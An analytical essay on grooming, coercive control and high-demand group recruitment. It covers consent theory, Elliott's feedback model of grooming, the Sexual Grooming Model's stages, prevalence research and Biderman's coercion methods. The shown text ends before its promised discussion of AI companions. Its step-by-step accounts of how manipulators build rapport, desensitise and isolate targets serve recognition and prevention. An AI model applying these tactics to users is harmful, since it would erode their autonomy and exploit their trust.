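# Grooming, coercive control and cult recruitment: why changing someone's values in small agreed steps is condemned, and whether AI companions can do it

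## Three patterns of gradual influence and the problem of consent

In child-abuse grooming, coercive control and recruitment into high-demand groups, one party leads another, the target, by small steps to accept treatment or values that the target would have refused at the outset. Each pattern has its own research literature, but all three raise the same moral problem, which is that the target usually said yes along the way. How this problem is resolved also matters for AI companions, the conversational systems that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support.

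A composite case shows the difficulty. Clare is twenty-six and new to a city. At a weekly discussion group she meets Mark, who helps to run it, and she agrees to dinner. She agrees to give the group a second evening each week, one she used to spend with friends. After a frightening walk home, she agrees to share her phone's location with him. She moves in with him because the rent is lower, and sends her wages to an account he manages because he is better with money. When her sister criticises him, she agrees to stop their phone calls for a while. Two years later, Clare asks Mark before she spends anything, tells him wherever she goes and has not seen her sister for a year. She now thinks that this is how a serious person lives. Nobody threatened her, but she would have left if Mark had described this life at their first dinner.

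Grooming means using a relationship to prepare a person to comply with exploitation that they would otherwise refuse or report. In *The Evolution of Grooming*, Lanning (2018) draws on more than thirty years at the FBI to trace the word to American investigators of the late 1970s. They were seeing offenders who already knew the child, often through youth organisations, and who used attention, gifts and privileges instead of the force that strangers had used. The investigators mostly called this seduction, and "grooming" first appeared in print in a 1984 article by Jon Conte. Research multiplied in the 2000s, when scholars began to divide the process into stages. *Toward a Universal Definition of Child Sexual Grooming* dates wide public awareness of the idea to 2011, when police arrested the American football coach Jerry Sandusky.

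Coercive control is a continuing pattern in which one partner or relative dominates another by restricting, monitoring, isolating and frightening them. Writers on domestic violence used the phrase in the 1980s, and the sociologist Evan Stark popularised it in his 2007 book *Coercive Control*. Stark argued that police and courts counted assaults one at a time and so missed most of what the victim endured. England and Wales made coercive control an offence in 2015.

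A high-demand group asks for extensive control over its members' time, relationships, money and beliefs. The everyday word is "cult", which took on much of its present hostile sense in the 1970s, when new religious movements were recruiting young adults and scholars began a long dispute over "brainwashing". Some officials now prefer a name that describes conduct. The Parliament of Victoria's *Inquiry into the recruitment methods and impacts of cults* (2026), in Australia, uses "coercive high-control groups" and examines behaviour rather than belief. It also recommended making group-based coercive control a crime, according to The Daily Aus' *Victorian inquiry report leaks details of cult survivors*, which would extend an idea applied to abuse in the home to the law on groups. The Parliament of Victoria's *Understanding the coercive practices of high-control groups* (2025) points out that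 some members grew up inside such groups. The puzzle about agreement hardly arises for them, but it does for people who chose to join.

### The argument

The puzzle consists of four claims, each plausible alone, that cannot all be true:

1. Clare agreed to every step.
2. When a person agrees to what someone does to her, her agreement makes it permissible.
3. A course of conduct that consists entirely of permissible steps is itself permissible.
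4. What Mark did to Clare over the two years was wrong.

Most people want to keep the verdict on Mark, so they have to reject one of the other claims. The main explanations of the wrong differ on which one to reject.

If the fault is that Mark hid from Clare where he was leading her, one can deny that she agreed in the sense that matters, since she did not know what she was agreeing to. The philosopher Tom Dougherty holds a strong version of this view. According to *Lies, Control, and Consent* (Bromwich and Millum, 2018), he thinks deception about a sexual encounter invalidates consent whenever it concerns a deal-breaker. Alternatively, one can grant that each yes was valid but deny that permissible steps must add up to a permissible whole. This second reply gets some support from Lanning, who notes that youth organisations find it hard to tell grooming from mentoring because the processes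 look much the same and only the result distinguishes them.

One explanation is that isolation and dependency made the later steps wrong. By the time Clare stopped calling her sister, she controlled no money and had few people left to ask. If that meant she was no longer free to refuse, she did not truly consent from roughly that point on, though she may still have consented to the dinner.

Other writers question whether agreement is enough to make an act permissible. Simmons (1998), in *Forms and conditions*, observes that consent is binding only when what is agreed to is acceptable. Most legal systems, for example, will not enforce an agreement to become a slave, however freely someone made it. Rees and Ichikawa (2024), in *Sexual Agency and Sexual Wrongs*, go much further. They argue that an adult's full consent to a relationship removes one ground for complaint, but that the other person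 can still seriously wrong her by having the relationship.

Finally, someone might deny that Mark did wrong by pointing to Clare's contentment or to some good purpose he had. They would have to explain why her contentment should count in his favour when he produced it.

### Assent, consent and later approval

Much of the disagreement is about what "agreed" means. In its weakest sense, it means momentary assent, which is saying yes to the present step or going along with it. A customer gives momentary assent when she taps "accept" beneath terms she has not read. In *Consent to Sexual Relations*, the philosopher Wertheimer calls the outward sign a "token" of consent and treats whether it changes what anyone else may do as a separate question. Medical ethics uses "assent" more narrowly. *Consent and Assent* (2019) describes it as the agreement of someone who lacks the competence to give full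 consent, typically a child in treatment or research. Momentary assent is broader because competent adults can give it too, as Clare did at every step.

Valid consent is agreement that makes an act permissible, because the person is competent, sufficiently informed and free to refuse. A patient who agrees to a knee operation after the surgeon has explained the risks, and who was free to refuse, permits what would otherwise be an assault. Dougherty (2021) makes clear in *Consent* that how competent, informed and free a person must be is an open question. Simmons does not count agreement as valid consent if someone extracts it by coercion, undue influence, exploitation or an unfair bargaining advantage, but each of those terms also needs interpreting.

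Wertheimer argues that analyzing the word "consent" cannot settle how high to set these standards, and that the choice is a moral one. High standards protect people from acts they did not really choose, but they also prevent some people from validly consenting to what they do want. If Clare's consent was invalid from the start because she was lonely and new to the city, then so was the consent of many people in happy couples who met in similar circumstances.

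Later approval is the target's endorsement, after the change, of the values or the life they now have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that opens careers to her and sharpens her powers of self-criticism. Suppose she is glad of it ten years later. Her approval is genuine, but it did not exist when the teacher acted, so it could not have given him permission. If it justifies what he did, it must do so in some other way.

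Contentment at the time is also weak evidence. Rees and Ichikawa argue that people are generally well placed to know that they are consenting, and to know that someone is mistreating them when they judge that someone is, but much worse placed to know that nobody is. A predatory relationship can damage the judgment needed to detect it, and even when it doesn't, the person may recognize the mistreatment only years later or never. By this reasoning, Clare's report that she agreed deserves a good deal of trust, but her report that all is well deserves less.

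### Three accounts of manipulation

Nobody forced Clare, so manipulation is the most likely thing to have undermined her consent. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, but they don't agree on how to define it. Most proposed definitions fall into three groups, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises serious objections to each.

On one account, manipulation bypasses the target's reason. Subliminal advertising would be the pure case if it worked as people imagine, because it would change behaviour without involving deliberation. Few real tactics bypass reason completely, so many defenders of the account require only that the influence be hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, for example, hold that manipulators influence people in ways they are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. But this requirement excludes nagging,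 guilt trips and peer pressure, which work in plain view. Broadening the account to cover every non-rational influence would include graphic smoking warnings and dressing up for an interview, which hardly anyone would call manipulative. Massimo Renzo offers a more promising variant, on which a manipulator needs the target's reason to be working and exploits it, so that she responds badly to the reasons she has. That fits stepwise influence rather well. Clare had a sensible reason for every step, and on Renzo's view Mark could have used those reasons to manipulate her.

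A second family of accounts ties manipulation to trickery. A liar gives his target a false belief, and a manipulator may cause other faulty states too. In a 1996 paper, Robert Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards to meet, and that a manipulator tries to make them fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it is out of place, and attention if it fixes on what matters less. Shakespeare's Iago does all of this to Othello. Mark did it to Clare if he told her that her sister was jealous, knowing that she was not, or if he increased her fear after the walk home until it was greater than the danger warranted. But if he believed what he told her and her fear was reasonable, he didn't trick her, and on this account he probably didn't manipulate her. Charm offensives and emotional blackmail are also hard for the account to explain, since they need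 not make the target believe or feel anything faulty.

A third account treats manipulation as pressure. In a 1986 book on informed consent, Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a doctor who lets a patient know that he will be upset if she refuses a drug. She isn't convinced that she needs it, but she takes it to stay on good terms with him. She could have resisted, but it would have been awkward and difficult. On this account, manipulation exerts more pressure than persuasion, which exerts none, and less than coercion. This fits the later part of Clare's story best, because the more she relied on Mark, the more she would lose by displeasing him. It fails as a theory of all manipulation, since misdirection puts no pressure on anyone, and most of its proponents claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate. Joel Rudinow and others define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, which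 covers the cases but leaves it unclear why both count as manipulation.

Consent is defective in a different way on each of the three accounts. Hidden influence and trickery mainly affect whether Clare was sufficiently informed, while pressure mainly affects whether she was free to refuse. Medical ethicists widely accept that manipulation undermines consent in these ways, but Sarah Buss argues that a manipulated person still makes her own choice, and that courtship involves a good deal of harmless manipulation. Sophie Gibert also disagrees, holding that manipulation is never wrong in itself and that, when it is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some independent right. If Gibert is correct, calling Mark a manipulator doesn't show that he wronged Clare, and we still have to identify which of her rights he infringed. Harm can't fully explain the wrong either, because most people think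 manipulation can be wrong even when it leaves its target better off.

### Why the case of children is special

Condemning the grooming of a child requires none of this analysis, because a child's assent never authorises sexual contact, however willing the child appeared. Lanning found that people often misread a groomed child's compliance as consent, and that many, including advocates for children, seem to need to believe that every case involved force or threats. But the law does not require a threat, and Lanning answers that children can be victims simply because of their age, even if they cooperated.

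There is more than one way to explain why the assent does not count. Finkelhor (1979), in *What's wrong with sex between adults and children?*, argued that such sex is wrong because children cannot give full and informed consent. He preferred this to an argument from harm, which relied on an empirical assumption he did not think was firmly established at the time. The consent argument holds regardless of the evidence of harm in a particular case.

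Criminal codes often make a young person's agreement irrelevant to the adult's guilt, without declaring that young people are incapable of agreeing. Rees and Ichikawa cite the Canadian code, under which a complainant's consent is no defence to certain sexual offences if the complainant is under sixteen. They think some teenagers can consent, but they still condemn the adult.

Sexual contact with a child is forbidden even without the gifts, the secrecy and the gradual approach, so grooming cannot show how much the gradual process adds to the wrong. Understanding that process is still very important, because it explains why children comply, keep silent and disclose late, and it helps adults protect them.

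With competent adults, the verdict can change with the circumstances. Suppose Mark had told Clare at the start what he wanted, or she had kept her own bank account, or her sister had visited every month. If any one of these changes would make his conduct look markedly better, the feature it removes was probably part of what made his conduct wrong.

Rees and Ichikawa give their own example, involving adults. Taylor, a twenty-year-old student, becomes infatuated with Gregory, a professor in his mid-forties, who notices and encourages it. He mixes personal messages into his academic feedback, the correspondence grows more intimate, and they begin a secret affair. Rees and Ichikawa prefer to say that Taylor consented and that Gregory wronged her anyway. Many would say instead that the imbalance of power made consent impossible, but Rees and Ichikawa argue that this view later leaves Taylor with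 a bad choice between giving up the belief that Gregory wronged her and concluding that she had been incapable of deciding for herself. They call the latter agential demotion.

The argument is a strong objection to the idea that people cannot consent simply because they are students or employees. It is weaker where consent fails because of something the other party did. A patient whose surgeon lies about the risks has not validly consented, even though she is competent to do so. Rees and Ichikawa ask what more Taylor would have had to do to consent, and the answer may be that she had done enough but Gregory had hidden too much. To decide whether he hid anything that mattered, we would have to examine the process that led to her agreement, which is never necessary in a child's case.

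Adult cases are also limited as evidence. Many coercive-control relationships involve violence or threats, which are enough to make them wrong, just as a child's age is enough in cases of child grooming. The informative adult cases are those without threats, like Clare's, and the early months of the others, before the first threat.

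## Grooming: preparing a person to accept exploitation

Researchers have proposed many models of grooming, and two are especially useful for comparing it with other kinds of gradual influence. Ian Elliott's self-regulation model explains how a groomer decides what to do next, and the Sexual Grooming Model divides groomers' behavior into stages that parents and teachers can learn.

### Elliott's feedback model

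Elliott's *A Self-Regulation Model of Sexual Grooming* combines three earlier accounts of how offenders approach children. He defines grooming broadly, as behaviour meant to prepare a target whose compliance is necessary or useful for an unlawful or exploitative purpose. On this definition, grooming starts when the two people make contact and ends when the groomer first gets what he wants, so it excludes choosing the target beforehand and keeping the target quiet afterwards.

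Elliott takes his mechanism from control theory, the study of systems that keep some quantity near a chosen level. A thermostat, for example, compares the temperature of a room with the temperature its owner has set. If the room is too cold, the thermostat turns the heating on and keeps testing until the room is warm enough. If an open window lets heat out, the heating stays on for longer. The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier had already applied the idea to human goals. They added that a person who keeps falling short can also lower the standard or give up.

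In the first phase, which Elliott calls potentiality, the groomer runs four such loops at once. The first regulates rapport, the closeness that comes from attention, warmth and, later, ease in each other's company. The second regulates incentive, the target's reason to go along, which may be money or gifts, approval, curiosity, or fear of losing something. The third regulates disinhibition, the weakening of the target's ability to respond clearly. Alcohol is the obvious example, though Elliott suggests that being online may have some of the same effect. The fourth regulates security, the risk that someone discovers who the groomer is or what he is after. For each loop, the groomer has a rough idea of how much is enough and keeps working until he thinks he has reached it. Like the open window, the target can disturb the process, because a child has wishes of their own and may not react as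 planned.

In the second phase, disclosure, the groomer reveals his aim in small amounts, starting with whatever is least likely to alarm the target. This loop is meant to reduce the target's sensitivity to the subject. Elliott likens the groomer to an amateur therapist misusing exposure therapy, in which a patient gradually faces something they fear. If the target reacts well, or hardly reacts, the groomer goes a little further. If the target recoils, he can return to the four loops of the first phase to repair the damage before trying again. The more rapport he has already built, the less a bad reaction harms his efforts.

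According to Elliott, a groomer watches for signs that the target has come to tolerate one step before he tries the next, so the target's reactions largely determine the size of each step. A survivor may look back and find no moment when refusal seemed obviously called for. This does not mean she was careless, because the groomer was looking for steps she would not see a clear reason to refuse. Whether agreeing to a small request makes people more willing to accept a larger one is a separate question, which psychologists have studied in experiments on compliance.

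Grooming can take minutes or years, and Elliott outlines three routes. On the mentor route, the groomer puts a lot of effort into building rapport and offering incentives, and desensitises the target slowly. On the coercive route, he relies on pressure and takes less time. On the expeditious route, he guards against detection but otherwise goes almost straight to the disclosure. Elliott doubts whether a highly coercive approach still counts as grooming.

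This flexibility makes the model hard to test. If a groomer shows no warmth, a defender of the model can say that the groomer set a very low standard for rapport. Elliott calls the model provisional and offers no new data for it. Its most testable claim is that groomers adjust to resistance, and a little evidence supports it. The National Children's Advocacy Center's *The Manipulation (Grooming) of Victims in Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), a research bibliography, summarises a 2023 study by Thomas and colleagues. They analysed interviews with ten people who had suffered technology-assisted abuse between the ages of nine and fifteen. All the perpetrators seemed to adapt when the child resisted. But their methods included isolating and threatening the child, which look more like Elliott's coercive incentives than the repair of a friendship.

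Elliott wanted a model that would also apply outside sexual abuse, so he did not try to explain why the groomer has his goal. Some earlier models had included the offender's low self-esteem or lack of empathy, which tied them to one sort of offender. Traffickers and terrorist recruiters also need someone's compliance and would also risk exposure by asking for everything at once. Elliott cites work by Charvat on recruiters who feed propaganda to a chosen person, sometimes for a long time, before that person learns who the recruiters are. He leaves it to specialists in trafficking and terrorism to find out how well the model fits.

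### The Sexual Grooming Model

Winters, Jeglic and Kaylor (2020), in *Validation of the Sexual Grooming Model of Child Sexual Abusers*, credit Elliott with advancing the field but think his model is hard to understand and apply. They wanted a list of behaviours that other people could observe and researchers could count. Their model has five stages:

1. Victim selection: the abuser picks a child who seems vulnerable, for example because the child is lonely or poorly supervised.
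2. Gaining access and isolation: he finds ways to be with the child and away from other adults.
3. Trust development: he wins the confidence of the child, and often of the people around the child.
4. Desensitisation: he gradually accustoms the child to sexual content and physical contact.
5. Post-abuse maintenance: he acts to keep the abuse going or to keep the child silent.

By Elliott's definition, the first and last of these are not grooming. According to *The Sexual Grooming Scale Victim Version*, Winters and Jeglic proposed the first four in 2017, and Winters and colleagues added the fifth, post-abuse maintenance, in 2020.

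To validate the model, Winters and colleagues first searched the literature and drew 77 candidate behaviours from 51 articles and books. They then looked for the authors of that literature and managed to reach 44 of them, of whom 18 completed a survey. Each expert rated every stage and every behaviour from 1, not relevant, to 4, very relevant. The score for an item was the share of experts who gave it a 3 or a 4:

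score = (number of experts rating the item 3 or 4) ÷ 18

Winters and colleagues kept items that scored at least 0.78, which in practice meant that at least 14 experts supported them. All five stages passed, each with the support of 16 or 17 experts. Of the behaviours, 42 passed and 35 failed. Those that failed included babysitting, giving a child a lift home, being helpful to others and using physical force.

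A result like this establishes content validity, meaning that specialists think the list covers the right things. It doesn't establish that abusers do these things, or do them in this order. Some agreement was also to be expected, because the list was compiled from publications in the experts' own field. Winters and colleagues reply that the experts must have been judging critically, since they rejected almost half the items. The rejections do suggest that the experts didn't approve whatever they were shown, but they could still share a mistaken picture of how abuse happens. Winters and colleagues acknowledge that the model still needs to be tested on actual cases. They also think that an abuser may skip stages, combine them, or go back to building trust when a child resists, much as Elliott's feedback loop would predict.

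### How common it is

Winters and colleagues cite two studies, from 1978 and 1998, that put the share of child sexual abusers who groom their victims at 30 to 45%. Recent figures are far higher. In a 2024 survey summarised by the National Children's Advocacy Center, Winters and other colleagues asked 1,045 adult survivors of child sexual abuse which of the 42 behaviours they had experienced. Ninety-nine per cent reported at least one, and the average was 14.25. Jeglic (2024), in *New Study Finds that Sexual Grooming Present in 99% of all Cases*, gives the range as 0 to 36. *Sexual Grooming Behaviors*, a presentation by Winters (2023), lists the 30 to 45% figure under prevalence, next to a 99% figure from a survey before the 2024 one.

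The older figure is a share of abusers and the newer one is a share of victims, so the difference between them doesn't show a rise. If abusers who groom have more victims each, they will account for a larger share of victims than of abusers. But the low threshold in the new survey probably matters more. One behaviour from a list of 42 is enough, and some of the items describe the child. In the 2024 survey, 68% of survivors said that the abuser had picked a child who was compliant or trusting. Anyone who ticked only that item still counted towards the 99%. So did anyone whose abuser did nothing on the list except tell the child to keep quiet after the abuse.

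People who were never abused would often pass the same threshold. In *Identification of red flag child sexual grooming behaviors*, Jeglic, Winters and Johnson (2022) gave 502 such people an adapted version of the questionnaire about a man they had known well as children. About three-quarters ticked the item about being compliant or trusting. The 99% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many abusers deliberately prepared a child. The average number of behaviours is more informative, because it was below seven for people who had not been abused.

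Jeglic concludes that grooming is a matter of degree, and that it was wrong to divide people into groomers and non-groomers. If she is right, nobody can say what percentage of abusers groom without first choosing a cut-off, and the percentage will depend heavily on that cut-off. *Prevalence and pattern of child sexual abuse among secondary adolescents in Sokoto*, a Nigerian school survey, reports grooming in 54% of cases, which falls between the two extremes.

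Estimates of online grooming vary for similar reasons. *The Role of Technology in the Perpetration of Childhood Sexual Abuse* reports rates from 9.6% to 29.8%, depending on the child's age and gender. Adelaide University's *Grooming related messages reach almost two thirds of children* describes a survey of about 300 Australians aged ten to seventeen, nearly two-thirds of whom had received at least one grooming-related message from an online stranger in the past year. Katie Logos, who led the research, attributes the difference partly to a broader definition. Her team counted friendly questions about a child's interests as well as sexual requests. They also included messages from any stranger, whether or not the child thought the sender was an adult, so some senders may have been other children making friends.

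How an abuser grooms also depends on his relationship to the child. In a 2026 study of 918 survivors, Jeglic and colleagues compared four kinds of abuser. Those in the community, which in their earlier work meant people such as coaches, teachers and religious leaders, used the most grooming behaviours, especially to gain access and build trust. Abusers within the family tended to have younger victims, to continue for longer and to tell the child more often not to disclose the abuse. Friends and romantic partners mostly abused adolescents and relied more on emotional intimacy, while acquaintances used fewer overt grooming behaviours. Community abusers may groom more than relatives do because they have to earn the access and trust that a relative already has.

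### Why it is hard to recognise

Good relatives and coaches also give children attention, treats and time. On their own, many of the behaviours in the model can be ordinary kindness, and Jeglic and colleagues quote an earlier review's suggestion that motive might be the only difference between such kindness and grooming. Observers can't see motive, so researchers have tested how much people can infer from the behaviour.

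Jeglic and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which Winters and Jeglic gave 525 undergraduates a short story about an adult and a child. Students whose story contained grooming behaviours rated the likelihood of abuse at about 30 out of 100, against about 20 for the others, so even they thought abuse unlikely. Isolation and touch worried them most. Spenard and Cash found a similar ability to recognise grooming among 156 students in 2022. But when Winters and Jeglic gave 393 students one of six stories in 2017, the ratings for the story without grooming were no different from the rest.

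The 2016 experiment also found a hindsight bias. Winters and Jeglic told some of the students that the adult had gone on to abuse the child. According to Winters and colleagues, the result showed that people who know the outcome overestimate how well they could have predicted it. Spenard and Cash found the same bias. It affects how people judge everyone close to a real case. After an arrest, the gifts and trips look like obvious warnings and a mother who allowed them looks negligent, although the experiments suggest that most of her critics would have allowed them too.

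Parents may also be too confident that they can spot grooming. National Children's Alliance's *How Good Are Parents at Recognizing Grooming?* (2024), a podcast episode with Jeglic, introduces recent research by warning that people overestimate this ability. Stereotypes make grooming harder to recognise. In a 2026 experiment by Spenard and colleagues, summarised by the National Children's Advocacy Center, the 145 participants recognised grooming more accurately when the adult in the story was a man.

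Jeglic and colleagues asked which behaviours differ between abusive and harmless relationships. They compared 411 adults who had been abused as children with 502 who had not. The abused group answered questions about their abuser. The others answered about the man they had had most contact with among family, friends and acquaintances, or community figures such as coaches. The abused group reported an average of 13.68 behaviours and the others 6.78. The groups differed on 38 of the 42 behaviours, but the size of the difference varied widely.

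| What the adult did | Abused group | Non-abused group |
|---|---|---|
| Was charming or likeable | 72% | 75% |
| Gave rewards or privileges | 24% | 19% |
| Gave the child a lot of attention | 58% | 30% |
| Did activities alone with the child | 59% | 29% |
| Encouraged secrets | 32% | 3% |
| Separated the child from peers and family | 29% | 2% |

Secrecy, separation and the behaviours in the desensitisation stage are much better signs of grooming than charm and gifts, which are almost no help in identifying it. The abused group averaged 3.16 on the desensitisation behaviours and the others 0.44. A 2026 study by Metcalf and colleagues, also in the National Children's Advocacy Center's bibliography, found that professionals make a similar distinction. The 99 psychologists and educators in the study regarded every desensitising behaviour as a red flag, but only a little over a quarter of the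 behaviours that merely strengthen a relationship.

Even a strong sign can mislead if abuse is uncommon among the adults in question. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 20 of every 1,000 men close to a child are abusers. Going by the percentages in the table, about 12 of the 20 would give the child a lot of attention, but so would about 290 of the other 980. About one in 25 of the attentive men would therefore be an abuser. About 6 abusers and 20 other men would separate the child from family and friends, so a little less than one in four of the men who did this would be an abuser. That is ample reason to ask questions, but not proof. Winters and colleagues therefore advise looking for several behaviours together and for behaviours that are unusually frequent.

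The comparison has some weaknesses. Everyone was recalling childhood, and the abused group knew that the man had gone on to abuse them, so hindsight may also have affected their answers. The groups also answered different questions, as survivors had to say why they thought the abuser had selected them, while the others had to say why they thought the man had spent time with them. Involvement in youth organisations was much more common among the harmless men, at 42% against 9%, probably because Jeglic and colleagues had told a third of the non-abused group to choose someone like a coach or teacher. These weaknesses seem unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one for separation from family.

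### Punishing preparation

Grooming may not become unmistakable until after the abuse, so some legislatures have made certain kinds of preparation a crime. In England and Wales, section 15 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 applies to an adult who has met or communicated with a child under sixteen and then meets the child, or arranges or travels to meet them, intending to commit a sexual offence. The adult is guilty even if the police stop him on the way and he never touches the child. The prosecution must prove the intention, so being friendly to children is still legal.

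In *Online Grooming and Preventive Justice* (2017), the philosopher Tom Sorell defends the criminalisation of online grooming. He answers the objection that someone who has only prepared for a serious crime has not yet committed it and might still turn back, which would also count against laws on preparing for terrorism. The objection is serious when the law punishes bad intentions alone, but weaker against section 15, which requires the adult to have acted on his intention. It would be perverse to make a child go through with the meeting to find out whether the adult changes his mind, and he may already have harmed the child. The philosopher Lauren Leydon-Hardy argues that grooming damages the target's judgement.

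Many other countries have laws against grooming, though these are often narrower. Winters and colleagues report that 63 countries had laws on the online solicitation of minors by 2017, but that many of these laws don't cover grooming in person. American federal law makes it a crime to persuade, induce, entice or coerce someone to travel between states for illegal sexual activity, and several states have similar laws without the travel requirement. These statutes seldom specify which behaviours count as grooming. Because many of the behaviours are innocent on their own, a list of forbidden acts would probably criminalise too many people.

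Grooming also comes up in trials for abuse itself. The National Children's Advocacy Center summarises two studies of how American lawyers deal with it. In a 2026 survey of 51 attorneys, 88% had used the concept in their cases. But in the transcripts of 134 trials, Denne and Stolzenberg (2023) found that only 1.8% of the attorneys' questions addressed grooming behaviour.

### Families, institutions and adults

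Abusers often need to win over other people as well as the child. Winters and colleagues describe familial grooming, in which an abuser gains the trust of parents or carers so that they let him see the child and doubt any later accusation. In the comparison by Jeglic and colleagues, 25% of survivors said that the abuser had manipulated their family to reach them, while 8% of the other participants said this about the man they had chosen to describe. An abuser may also groom an institution by building a good reputation or seeking a post that brings him into contact with children. In a 2024 study, Winters and Jeglic examined 156 files on volunteers whom the Boy Scouts of America had expelled on suspicion of abuse between the 1960s and the 1990s. According to a summary by the National Children's Advocacy Center, the most common grooming behaviours were those used to gain access to a child and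 isolate him.

These adults are targets too, but the abuser usually deceives them about his purpose rather than changing their values through a series of concessions. A mother who agrees to a camping trip, for example, believes it is harmless. Familial grooming shows that a concealed aim can harm even people whom nobody has led step by step.

Some abusers also justify, minimise or deny to themselves what they are doing, which Winters and colleagues call "personal grooming". Steely Smith and ten-Bensel (2024) found this in interviews with 50 women convicted of sexual offences against children, for whom the process continued throughout the offending. Abusers may therefore not see their conduct for what it is, because they may also have persuaded themselves in small steps that it is affection.

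Researchers know much less about the grooming of adults for exploitation than of children. The Sexual Grooming Model, the questionnaire based on it and the red-flag comparison are all about children, although Elliott's definition has no age limit and he says a theory of grooming should cover adult victims of sexual assault and exploitation. Grooming is also harder to recognize when the target is an adult, because two adults may end up in a relationship that both want, and Elliott cites a suggestion that grooming resembles ordinary courtship.

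Mark's treatment of Clare has much in common with Elliott's two phases. He gained her trust at the discussion group and over dinner, offered her safety and a lower rent, and asked for more after she accepted each request. But Elliott's model starts with someone who already has an exploitative goal and needs the target's compliance to reach it. Mark groomed Clare if he meant from the first dinner to control her money and movements. Clare ends up living the same life either way, but the model fits Mark less well if he only ever wanted the next concession and getting it made him want another.

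## Coercive control: domination built up through a pattern of conduct

Coercive control concerns Clare's present freedom, so whether Mark controls her depends on how he treats her now and what she can still do without his permission. It doesn't depend on what he wanted when they met two years ago, which we would need to know to decide whether he groomed her.

### A crime against liberty

In *Coercive Control*, Evan Stark, who founded one of the first shelters for battered women in the United States, describes abusive partners who combine repeated physical abuse with intimidation, isolation and control. He asks readers to treat this as a crime against liberty and to give up the injury model, which measures abuse by the wounds it leaves. According to Elezaj (2021), who summarises a review of the book, Stark is less concerned with what men do to women than with what they prevent women from doing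 for themselves.

The control extends to the details of daily life. Stark's examples include food logs and rules about how a woman dresses, speaks and works. Crying Out for Justice's *What is Coercive Control?* (2016), a post on an advocacy blog, adds control over phone calls and social activity, and notes that physical violence may be absent or seem legally minor.

Rules that may each be a small burden alone become much more restrictive in combination. A woman who has to account for every pound can still walk to a friend's house, and one who has to answer her phone within minutes can still take a bus to see a solicitor. If she has to do both, and her partner also tracks her phone, she can hardly go anywhere without his finding out. Each rule also gives him a reason to check on her, and when he finds a lapse, he has a reason to add another rule.

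Counting violent incidents misses most of coercive control. Suppose the police visit a couple twice in two years, each time because he pushed her. Their file lists two minor assaults but leaves out the days when she obeyed him, because her obedience gave nobody a reason to call them. If his control became complete, the visits would probably stop, and anyone counting incidents would conclude that things had improved. Stark also re-examined the cases of three women tried for crimes committed in the context of abuse, and argued that their reactions make sense only if we see them as victims of coercive control.

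Coercive control can't be wrong only because it takes away liberty, since people who live together always give some up. The parents of a newborn, for example, can do very little of what they used to do. Stark's account therefore has to distinguish between giving up a freedom and having a partner take it away. This is hardest when, as with Clare, the partner asked her to give it up and she agreed.

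In *Criminalisation of Coercive Control*, Fitz-Gibbon, Walklate and Meyer (2020) find the same idea in earlier work by Dobash and Dobash (1979), Schechter (1982) and Ptacek (1999). The opinion column *Women are safe only when they are free and equal* reports that Stark credited his collaborator Flitcraft with co-creating the idea. It also reports that earlier writers had used the term for the treatment of hostages and prisoners of war.

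### From the prison camp to the home

After the Korean War, the US Air Force interviewed its returning prisoners at length about how Chinese interrogators had tried to extract false confessions from them. Biderman published the findings in 1957 in *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War*. About half of the 235 airmen whom the Chinese returned had some direct experience of these attempts. Biderman sorted the methods into eight kinds and judged the effect of each. The last column of the table adds a rough domestic counterpart, which is not in his paper.

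| Method | Effect on the prisoner | A domestic counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Removes social support and makes him dependent on the interrogator | Discouraging contact with friends and family |
| Monopolising perception | Fixes his attention on his immediate predicament | Constant calls and questions |
| Exhaustion | Weakens his ability to resist | Arguments that last most of the night |
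| Threats | Create anxiety and despair | Threats to hurt her or take the children |
| Occasional indulgences | Give him a reason to comply and stop him getting used to deprivation | Affection after cruelty |
| Displays of complete power and knowledge | Suggest that resistance is futile | Showing that he knows where she has been |
| Degradation | Makes resisting seem worse for his self-esteem than giving in | Insults and humiliating rules |
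| Enforcing trivial demands | Forms a habit of compliance | Rules about clothes, food and housework |

Biderman deliberately left torture off the list. Many of the men had suffered violence, but seldom as part of a systematic effort to get a confession. When interrogators did use violence to get confessions, they were particularly likely to fail completely. Fear of violence seems to have been more useful, and they encouraged it with vague threats. They also made men stand or sit at attention for very long periods, in one case for a week with only brief breaks. The pain then came directly from the prisoner's own effort to hold the position, so he was struggling against himself as well as his captor.

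Biderman thought much of the process was a kind of teaching. The interrogators seldom stated their demands, so the prisoners had to learn by trial and error what would satisfy them. Many were gratified when they finally did. Police and inquisitors had used these methods for centuries. But no airman behaved entirely like the repentant criminal his captors wanted. Almost all mixed compliance with resistance, and mostly they resisted. The study is therefore better evidence that pressure can produce obedience than that it can replace a person's values.

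The psychiatrist Judith Herman later compared political and domestic captivity, and suggested that coercive control may have similar psychological effects in both (quoted on the blog Powerscourt, 2007).

The moral situation is different at home. An airman never agreed to his captivity, knew who his enemy was, and was under guard from the first day. A controlling partner has to confine his target using things she gives him, such as her passwords, her wages and her willingness to cancel plans. She chose him, often loves him, and could have left during much of the time he was doing this. An airman could recognise a favour from his interrogator as a tactic, but a woman whose partner brings her flowers after a frightening evening can remember months when he was kind for no reason, and she may sensibly hope they are coming back.

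A woman who chooses to live with a man has not agreed to let him decide whom she may phone. People hesitate to call her a captive when he does, because she chose the relationship.

### How care turns into control

Controlling relationships often begin happily. University of Cambridge's *Study shows how domestic abusers build ‘trauma bonds’ with victims before violence* reports that many of the women described early "love-bombing", in which a new partner overwhelms someone with affection. The men talked about their own traumatic childhoods, drew out the women's histories in return, and later used what they had learned to control them. All the women in the study reported childhood trauma, so most controlling relationships may not start this way. One woman recalled her partner's sudden changes of mood: "I spent hours thinking if I did something to make him switch." She was trying to work out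 unstated demands, much as Biderman's prisoners had.

A caring request can turn into a rule without anyone saying so. Suppose a man asks his girlfriend to text him when she gets home. At first she likes the kindness of it. One evening she forgets, and he sulks for two days. After that she texts to avoid another sulk, and what used to be an affectionate message has become an obligation. If he then asks her to text when she sets out as well, that is very little more than she already does.

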